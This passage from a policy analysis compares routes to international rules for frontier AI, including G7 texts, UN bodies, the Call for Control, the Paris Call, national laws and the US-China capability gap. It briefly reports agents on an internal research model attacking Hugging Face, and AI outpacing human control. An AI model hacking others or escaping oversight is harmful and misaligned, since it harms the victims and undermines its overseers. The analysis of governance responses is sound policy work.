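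In June 2025 the other G7 members gave way and agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from top-up taxes collected by the home country or third countries. Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. More than 140 governments accepted a version of this arrangement in January 2026. American companies can still owe a top-up tax to the country where they make the profit, so the original deal survived in part.

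### What AI has in common with these cases

| What helped | Missiles | Money laundering | Minimum tax | AI under the Hiroshima Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear test | A list, with a payload and a range | Forty recommendations, with grades | 15% | Eleven actions without numbers |
| Someone who checks | Export officials in each country | Assessors from other countries | Tax authorities | Nobody |
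| Something outsiders need | Missile parts | Banks and investment | Access to large markets | Chips, models and customers |
| A cost for ignoring the text | Lost supplies, US sanctions | More expensive banking, less investment | Another country takes the tax | Some embarrassment |
| US support | Yes, with its own reading since 2020 | Yes | Withdrawn in 2025 | For voluntary texts only |

In the table, AI does best on the row about what outsiders need. G7 countries have most of the frontier developers and many of the customers, but they have not made following the Code of Conduct a condition of access to either.

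A clear test is harder to set for AI than for missiles. The missile regime has kept its 300 km range threshold since 1987, but a limit on training compute goes out of date much sooner as training methods improve. Whoever runs an AI regime would need the authority to revise its limits often, and members that must agree by consensus may not be able to do so.

The FATF's use of outside assessors is the easiest part to copy. The OECD already collects the companies' reports, and governments have specialists who test models. If those specialists graded what companies do and published the results, customers and insurers could react much as banks react to the grey list. Their reaction might be weaker, because a bank that deals carelessly with a listed country risks a fine from its own regulator, while a business that buys from an AI developer with a poor grade would face no penalty unless a law imposed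 one.

The missile regime mostly restrained countries that wanted to buy what its members could already make, whereas common AI rules would mostly restrain American companies. The minimum tax also mostly restrained American companies, and the United States pulled out and was given an exception by the others.

These cases support Martin-Bariteau's demand for regulators well, and better than they support his claim that voluntary texts have never worked. All three texts depended on binding national law, applied by licensing officers, bank supervisors and tax inspectors. The G7 did not need a treaty, but its members had to be willing to legislate.

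### The case for the United Nations

About one person in ten lives in a G7 country. The rest will also use AI, compete with it for work and suffer from any serious accident, but their governments have no vote at a G7 summit. Neither does China, the only country whose AI developers come close to the American ones. China, the United States and almost every other country are members of the UN.

The UN already has two bodies that deal with AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others compare their approaches. Its venue is Geneva for 2026 and New York for 2027. Neither body can make rules, and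 both deal only with non-military AI.

The United States objected even to the panel. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

The panel published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, on 21 September 2026, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Two days later its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also spoke at the meeting.

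Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cooperation across borders. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

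The Security Council is the one part of the UN that could impose rules on every member, because its decisions can be legally binding. Such a decision would fully answer the complaint about G7 texts. But five countries, including the United States and China, can each veto a resolution, so one that Trump disliked would fail. He had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

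### The Call for Control

The most detailed proposal for a new UN institution came from outside the G7. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, and the Paris Call cites it. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

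- Companies should have transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before a model's release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on what exists and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

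Twenty-two leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the text at its launch. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries among them, although Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also signed, which gives the text a range of support that no G7 statement has.

Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's history suggests that such a body could do useful work but may take years to establish. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and it was founded in 1957. The treaty that obliges most countries to accept its inspections took effect in 1970.

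The Call is much weaker than the IAEA's statute. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that it is not binding, creates no agency and names no thresholds. Its request for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, which cannot impose testing on their rivals. It also contains no request to slow down. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) wrote that the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN but wanted "practical solutions".

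Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, objects to spending time on a world agreement. He argues that negotiations would take years while AI companies carried on, and that European law and existing laws against hacking already apply to them. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said that reckless behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions. He may be too confident about "soon", given how long Italy's case against OpenAI took and how it ended. But Europeans can still enforce existing laws while governments negotiate.

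The UN would be slower than the G7. Its members agreed in September 2024 that they wanted a scientific panel, then took eleven more months to settle its terms, whereas the G7 wrote its Code of Conduct in just over five months. UN rules would have far greater formal reach, mainly because China is a member, and the UN would have a better claim to speak for the people AI affects. But its rules would lose some practical reach if the United States stayed out, since rules that American developers ignore would not cover most frontier development.

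### A coalition led by the United States

Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed nearly the opposite at the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026. They called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI at a closed lunch with the leaders, including Trump. The public account comes mainly from unnamed people who spoke to CNBC. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition* repeated that account and added that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead.

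Amodei wanted the members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, where approved users work with a model under set conditions. He also wanted them to trade chips and critical components with one another but not with China. He named cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence as risks to tackle together, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

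Under this plan, unlike the Hiroshima Process, a country that broke the coalition's rules could lose access to models and chips. The coalition could also include key chip suppliers outside the G7. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. The Netherlands takes part in the G7 only indirectly, through the EU.

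A coalition of this kind could move faster than the G7 if the United States made the decisions and the others accepted them. Events that week showed how quickly the United States could act, but also why the others might not accept its decisions. Days before the lunch, the Trump administration had made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its newest models, Mythos and Fable, citing national security. European governments were already worried that the United States had a "kill switch" for technology they depend on, and under the proposal they would depend on it more.

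The coalition would therefore have less legitimacy than the G7, where each member at least has to agree to the text. PYMNTS compared the coalition to "a kind of NATO for AI" and said that national security had replaced safety as the main concern. That worry is fair, because a coalition could efficiently decide who may use a frontier model without asking whether its developer can control it.

By September Amodei was asking the Security Council, with China present, for common testing standards and incident reports. This is compatible with the June proposal, because democracies could control the chips and still agree with China on a few dangers that threaten everyone. But China has less reason to cooperate with countries that are organising to keep chips from it.

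### Altman's forum

Some reports of the Évian lunch say that Altman backed the same coalition, but in his published words he asked instead for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial expert analysis of capabilities and risks, and give countries a place to cooperate. He did not say who should belong or lead, and he did not mention chips.

Shared tests would be useful even without the power to punish. If every developer ran the same tests under the same conditions, any country could write the required result into its own law. The FATF's recommendations work in much the same way. Altman's forum would still need members willing to pass such laws, and he proposed no penalty for countries or companies that ignored the standards.

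The forum could probably start sooner than a UN agency, since experts can agree on a test without settling what happens to those who fail it. It would have little speed advantage over the G7, which already has the OECD and a questionnaire in use, but it could reach much further if China joined. Its legitimacy would depend on who wrote the tests. Frontier companies know the most about their own models, so governments would be tempted to let them write the tests. If they did, those companies would control the rules, even though Altman said they should not shape the technology alone.

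The lunch produced no binding commitments, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Governments have not treated these routes as rivals. According to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026), Carney accepted American leadership at Évian, signed the Call for Control in September and discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders. Britain did not sign the Call at its launch but told the Security Council that it would put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency. The G20 includes China, India and Brazil as well as all seven G7 countries. It would bring the American and Chinese governments together without waiting for the whole UN, but like the G7 it works by consensus and cannot bind anyone.

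## Whether the G7 governments want the same rules

The agreements on missiles, money laundering and tax worked, as far as they did, because G7 members wrote them into national law. Common rules for frontier AI would need the same step, so the members' existing laws are a good guide to what they want. All seven governments have backed texts in favour of cooperating on AI risks, but they disagree about what the law should require developers to do. None of their joint texts limits how capable a model may become.

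### The members' laws

This table covers only duties aimed at developers of advanced AI. General laws on privacy, hacking and liability also apply to these developers, which is how Italy could act against ChatGPT in 2023.

| Member | Binding duty | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Who tests models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (EU AI Act) | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | AI Office; France also has a national institute, INESIA |
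| United States | No comparable federal law. California: publish a safety plan, follow it, report serious incidents. New York: similar duties from January 2027 | State attorneys general | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for a repeat violation in New York | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier AI | Nobody | None | AI Security Institute |
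| Japan | Cooperate with the government's AI measures | The government can investigate and advise | None | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | None specific to frontier AI | Nobody | None | Canadian AI Safety Institute |

The EU is the strictest by a wide margin. Its AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly thirty times as much as GPT-3. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The duties in the table have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The ceiling is

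maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% × worldwide annual revenue

For a developer with revenue of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. In California the same company could be fined up to $1 million per violation, so it would owe as much only after well over a thousand violations.

In November 2023, while negotiators were settling the final text of the EU AI Act, the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for general-purpose models. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first, partly because France and Germany had young AI companies to protect. The final Act included binding rules, so EU law now holds all three countries to a stricter policy than their governments asked for.

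California's law instead requires a company to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks if it has annual revenue above $500 million and trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The law makes the company's if-then commitments enforceable but leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the company. The company can still weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

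Britain, Japan and Canada rely mostly on cooperation. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies building the most powerful models, but the UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill to do so. Breese (2026) reported a month later in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Canada's government came closer by introducing an AI bill in 2022, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Japan's AI law of 2025 exists mainly to promote the technology, and companies pay no fine for ignoring official advice under it.

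### The American position

An order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government and share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025. That December he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so the California and New York rules exist against his administration's wishes.

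Trump has also clearly opposed slowing AI development. After Dario Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Axios. Later that month, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Instead of a law, Trump offered the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

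The accord's name uses "super intelligence", the administration's current term for what most people call AI, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) explains. The accord is therefore about the companies' AI work in general and is unrelated to the ban on superintelligence that 50,000 people had called for a year earlier.

The accord's value as a safety measure depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may publish. It does include Meta and xAI, neither of which had filed a report under the G7's own Hiroshima Process, but both of which wanted to be in the room with the president. That suggests developers take an American request seriously even when it is voluntary, and that the other six governments would gain a lot if Washington backed a common standard just as strongly.

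### Testing before release and after it

Governments also differ over when to test models. Testing before release can keep a dangerous model away from the public. This matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing after release can draw on how people have used the model, including in ways no tester thought of.

The EU requires developers to do both, but it does not require a licence to release a model. A company that follows the EU's code of practice sends the Commission a report on a model's risks around the time the model goes on sale. If the Commission later finds a serious problem, it can order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. The British and American institutes have also tested unreleased models, under agreements that let developers decline a test or release the model before testing is finished.

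Neither date helps with a model that the company never releases. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, and the EU's duties apply mainly to models placed on the European market. California's fines are much smaller, but its rules go further on internal use, requiring large developers to send summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from such use to the state, normally every three months.

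European law is the strictest overall, but it is weaker than California's on the kind of accident that has alarmed governments most. A common G7 standard could combine the European penalties with the Californian scope. No G7 member appears to have proposed this.

### Two refusals in Paris

The G7 governments first split openly at the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. Sixty-one countries initially signed the closing declaration, including France, Japan and Canada, according to TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025). MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025) reported that Germany, the European Union and China also signed. Italy signed too, leaving the United States and Britain as the only G7 governments that refused.

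The declaration called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable, and imposed no duties. A British government spokesperson objected that it did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", The Standard reported. Reuters quoted Downing Street as saying Britain would sign only what was in its national interest.

The American government gave no immediate reason for its refusal, but Vice-President JD Vance had warned in his speech at the summit that heavy regulation could kill a promising industry. If that was the reason, the United States objected to the text as a step toward heavier regulation, while Britain found it too weak on security. A firmer text on dangerous capabilities might have persuaded Britain but would probably have made the United States more opposed.

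Four months later, at the summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders of all seven countries agreed on a statement called *AI for Prosperity*. It dealt mainly with helping small companies and public services to use AI and with the energy that data centres need. It put no duties on frontier developers. The G7 agreed easily when the subject was adoption, which does not require any member to restrain a company.

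### France's presidency and the Évian summit

France took over the presidency in 2026 and moved safety back up the agenda. The digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May and adopted a declaration on safe AI, wider use of AI, resilient and efficient digital infrastructure, and the protection of young people online. They praised the revised reporting framework and welcomed a new action plan for the Hiroshima Process. They also endorsed seven common principles for protecting young people, including age checks and parental controls.

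Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, six days before the leaders met at Évian. On 13 June it announced it was closing access to both models because the US government had demanded, on security grounds, that no foreigner be able to use them. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) reported the order alongside the summit's results.

It was the most drastic step any G7 government took against a frontier model that year, and it came from the government most opposed to regulating such models. The step is consistent with that opposition if Washington sees frontier models as strategic assets, because it would then have reason to control who gets a model but little reason to control how fast a company builds the next one.

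At the summit, the other members responded by asking for access. The leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" of the United States use its most advanced models. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* explained that this would let G7 countries build better defences against cyberattacks from rivals such as China. In a joint statement, the leaders promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, added that it was in everyone's interest that people and companies could use the best models safely.

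A trusted-partner scheme could lead to common rules, because the United States could make access depend on how securely a country handles the models. Those rules would apply to users of frontier AI and add no new requirements for developers. The scheme would also give the other members a reason to avoid antagonizing the United States, which would complicate any decision to fine an American company. The proposal for a US-led coalition was presented at the same summit, which ended without binding commitments on either idea.

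### Canada's safety board

Canada has pressed hardest for a new institution. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had talked to his G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international AI safety body (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The government has since described it as a "global technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

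The G20 countries set up the FSB in 2009 to watch for dangers building up across the world's banks. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It cannot make law, so its members agree on recommendations, put them into effect at home and review one another's progress. Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired it for seven years, so he knows how much such a body can achieve without a treaty.

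The comparison suggests that a technology board could act quickly, but it is less encouraging about results. The FSB works because every member already has a bank regulator with the legal power to carry out its recommendations. Canada, Britain, Japan and the US federal government have no equivalent regulator for frontier AI, so a technology board would for now send most of its advice to governments that have nobody to carry it out.

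Carney said in China on 18 November that countries should at least develop ways of monitoring AI and share what they learn from incidents, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*. On 3 December, days after a cyberattack on a Canadian export-control system that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, Solomon told reporters that the board had become more urgent. But he would not say whether other governments had agreed to create it, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

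Unlike the digital ministers, finance officials have already practised responding to a crisis together. The G7's Cyber Expert Group brings together cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors. In April 2024, 23 authorities rehearsed their response to a large cyberattack on banks and market infrastructure across the G7. Officials learn from such exercises whom to call and what they may legally tell one another. The 2024 scenario did not depend on AI, but officials would need the same contacts in an attack by a group of AI agents, and would have much less time to use them. In November 2026 the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, called for countries to do more joint work on testing new AI models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

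### The ministers' meeting of 20 October

The digital ministers met again online on 20 October, and frontier AI was one of only two subjects. All seven members, the EU and the OECD took part. Jiji Press reported that the ministers agreed to strengthen cooperation on AI safety and to consider common methods for assessing risks. They also discussed how to share information and respond quickly when a cyberattack involves advanced AI.

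The meeting produced a chair's statement, which is the host's account of the discussion. France could therefore publish it without asking every government to agree to each sentence, as a joint declaration by the ministers would have required. At least one government may have been unwilling to sign a declaration, or the online meeting may only have left little time to negotiate one.

*G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the statement covers risks from the models themselves, whose security flaws and unintended behaviour could lead to loss of control, and risks from people who misuse them for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, and the statement expressly includes the period before a model goes on the market. They also saw a need for a coordinated and converging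 approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

That describes the problem better than the G7 did in 2023, but the next steps are weak. The ministers discussed measures that developers *could* take, and wanted developers to cooperate voluntarily. They considered several ways to coordinate among themselves, including a dedicated high-level group.

Such a group would have a real job to do. The G7 currently handles AI security through four separate channels:

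- the Digital and Technology Working Group;
- a working group of national cybersecurity agencies;
- the Cyber Expert Group of the finance ministries and central banks;
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministries.

If AI agents attacked a bank through a flaw in a widely used program, all four would have a claim to deal with the attack and none would clearly be in charge. The group is meant to connect them when a serious incident develops quickly. But the ministers did not set up the group, and 春夏冬 observes that Japan would have to decide which of its ministries should represent it before it could play much of a part.

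The Japanese delegation still had reason to be content, because the statement builds on existing work, including the Hiroshima Process, which Japan started and helps to run. A new institution would have reopened the question of who leads. The wider difficulty is that each government tends to prefer the forum in which it already has a role. Japan has the Hiroshima Process, Canada has its board, and Britain has its testing institute and the coming G20 presidency.

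### The Paris Call

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought together about 50 leaders, researchers and company heads, many by video, to agree on a declaration outside the G7, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It has three main parts, which the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) sets out in full.

First, governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to build a shared public store of tests. Second, everyone accepts responsibility according to their role. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments recognise that the law must make clear who is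 liable for large-scale damage, and offer protected channels for whistleblowers. The third part covers early warning, including work on a common way to classify incidents.

Developers promise mechanisms to shut down the models under their control, "including during training and internal use", and the examples given include pauses. This would cover a case like the attack on Hugging Face. But developers don't promise to use these mechanisms, and the signatories set no danger level at which a developer must stop, so the commitment falls short of a conditional pause.

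CeSIA, the French safety centre that compared the G7 questionnaire with EU law, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it also contains no shared limits on risk. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The critics are right, and the wording gives them ample support. Developers support outside evaluation only as far as it is "consistent with existing practices", so a company that admits few evaluators today can continue to admit few. Developers also promise strict compliance with safety standards, but only those that a competent national authority has set or recognised, so the force of the promise depends entirely on the country. The EU AI Act already supplies such standards in France, while Canada's government has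 not yet written any.

Macron could fairly reply that the Call gives those governments a reason to write common rules. He also got several major AI companies to endorse shutdown mechanisms and public results, which is more than the G7 ministers had achieved three weeks earlier.

### Who signed the Call

Accounts of the Paris Call list different signatories because the list changed. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's version of 10 November adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, bringing the total to nine, including four of the seven G7 members. The companies on the Dutch list include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Tokyo company Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but no longer on the Dutch one.

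Both versions call for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but only the Dutch one adds "verification". Neither explains what the governments would verify or how.

The United States, Germany and Italy are on neither list. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, so the administration was willing to talk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta also stayed out. Trump's earlier statements suggest a possible reason for the American absence, but neither BetaKit nor Stanciuc reports one that Washington gave.

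Germany's missing signature is harder to explain as a refusal. Its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had signed the Call for Control in September, which is bolder than the Paris text because it includes mandatory testing and a possible UN institution. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists the leaders who attended the Paris meeting, and the list doesn't include Merz, Italy's prime minister or any official representative of the EU. The missing signatures may simply mean that they were not in the meeting. Governments can still join, so the lack of a signature in November is weak evidence of what Germany or Italy will do later.

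Japan signed with a reservation. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported closer technical exchanges on assessing risk and offered the help of Japan's institute, but stressed that countries may monitor models in different ways. Japan took a similar position at Takasaki in 2023, when it wanted looser rules than the EU. Three and a half years of new models have made Japan keener to cooperate but have not changed its view on legislation.

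Governments could choose whether to join each of the texts in this table, which makes them better evidence of what a government wants than a G7 statement that every member had to accept:

| Text | Canada | France | Germany | Italy | Japan | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Call for Control, at its launch in September 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
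| Paris Call, list of 10 November 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | No | No | Expected | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last of the four texts is American, and it is the only one the United States joined. Its first ten signatories promise to protect AI supply chains, for instance by working together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The text does not cover how developers should test or control their models. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

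Canada is the only G7 member that signed all three of the others. The only two members with the same row of answers are Japan and Britain, which began on opposite sides and have matched since the autumn of 2026.

### Britain changes its position

The British government has changed its position more than any other. It refused a mild declaration in February 2025 and signed a more specific one 21 months later. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point, at which AI might improve itself with little or no human involvement.

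He was relying on a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose experts believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The issue had become concrete for his colleagues because the work and pensions ministry had just suffered a cyberattack in which AI appeared to have helped.

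Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes in general terms the four guardrails it would contain: people must be able to control AI and notice when it goes wrong; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI must serve the public good. The institute was to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

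A rule that people must always retain control of AI would be demanding if anyone enforced it. If nobody can yet show that a much more capable system will stay under control, the rule would forbid building one until somebody can. Burnham did not draw that conclusion. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them his institute's help, and he has set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He has conceded that Britain's existing approach may not always be enough. So far his government has changed how it describes the danger, but a bill in Parliament would be better evidence that it wants binding rules.

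### What all seven accept

Shared testing methods have the widest support. The October statement refers to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, where testing institutes compare their techniques. Canada, France, Japan, Britain and the United States are members, and the EU represents Germany and Italy. Members lose nothing by measuring models the same way, since each can still decide what to do about the results.

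All seven also accept the idea of telling one another about serious incidents. Their laws don't yet agree on what a developer should report, or how soon:

| Where | Time allowed for a first report |
|---|---|
| EU, under the code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
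| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| United Kingdom, Japan, Canada | No deadline specific to frontier AI |

Differences in what counts as a reportable incident matter more than differences in reporting deadlines. Most of what California counts as a critical safety incident involves death, injury or a catastrophe. A group of AI agents that hacks another company without hurting anyone could fall outside that definition, while in Europe the developer would have five days to report it. If the G7 governments agreed on a single list of reportable incidents, they would close this gap, which the events of July 2026 exposed, and no government would have to give up its general view of regulation. This seems the most useful step the G7 could realistically take next.

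The G7 governments disagree about whether AI rules should impose binding duties. The EU has such duties, and Britain and Canada talk as if they might want them. Japan prefers guidance, and the Trump administration opposes binding duties. The American position reflects the administration's views more than the country's, because two of the largest states have passed their own laws and Amodei's proposals are now before a Congress in which the Democrats have gained seats. A federal law would remove the main obstacle to a common G7 standard, whatever the other members had agreed by then.

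The G7 governments hardly differ on limits to development, since none of them is asking for any. The Call for Control appeared nine days after Amodei's essay but does not directly suggest a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted. In Japan, the demand for a halt has come from the Communist Party, which is in opposition. By November, Altman and Amodei were asking for firmer restraints on frontier development than any of the seven governments had proposed.

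The presidency passes to the United States on 1 January 2027. The Trump administration will then decide whether the ministers return to the high-level group, how much time they spend on frontier AI, and whether the "trusted partners" scheme goes any further.

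## Whether limits could hold without China

A G7 agreement to halt frontier training would not bind Chinese developers. Many opponents of a pause consider this a decisive objection. They argue that American companies would stop, Chinese companies would overtake them, and the world would get the same dangerous systems a little later from an authoritarian state. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

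The strength of this objection depends on how large the American lead is and how fast Chinese developers would move if the leading developers stopped.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one capability index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

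Epoch AI also measured how far open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, lag behind the frontier. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better than that model. The average gap was four months. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average gap was six months. The treatment of near-ties therefore changes the estimate by two months, which is a large difference when considering a six-month pause.

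*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking ability of open-weight models with that of the leading models. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The result covers only hacking, and AISI warned that it doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in ability seen in two closed American models in April 2026.

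The American testing centre, CAISI, got similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, as six to seven months behind in hacking.

Estimates of the gap from Chinese sources are smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of about 3%. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the lag at two to three months, according to VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc đang thu hẹp khoảng cách về AI với Mỹ*.

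A small gap in scores can hide a long gap in time, because every good model gets nearly full marks on an easy test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on school mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 78% respectively. Developers can tune a model to public tests, which may be why *How far behind are open models* found that these tests understate the gap by almost half.

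Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows the same split. It practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged it capable of much of the coding work that had made Anthropic rich. But British and American government testers found it well behind the leading American models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI, the American tester, based its own estimate of the model's hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate is rough. Although the first two findings matter more to customers, the hacking result matters more to the debate over a pause, because the worry there is about the most dangerous things a model can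 do.

### What six months would cost

A rough formula for the lead that remains after a pause is

remaining lead = g − s × P

where g is the lead in months, P is the length of the pause, and s is the speed of Chinese developers during it, as a fraction of their usual speed. The table assumes that they carry on at full speed (s = 1) and that the paused companies gain nothing.

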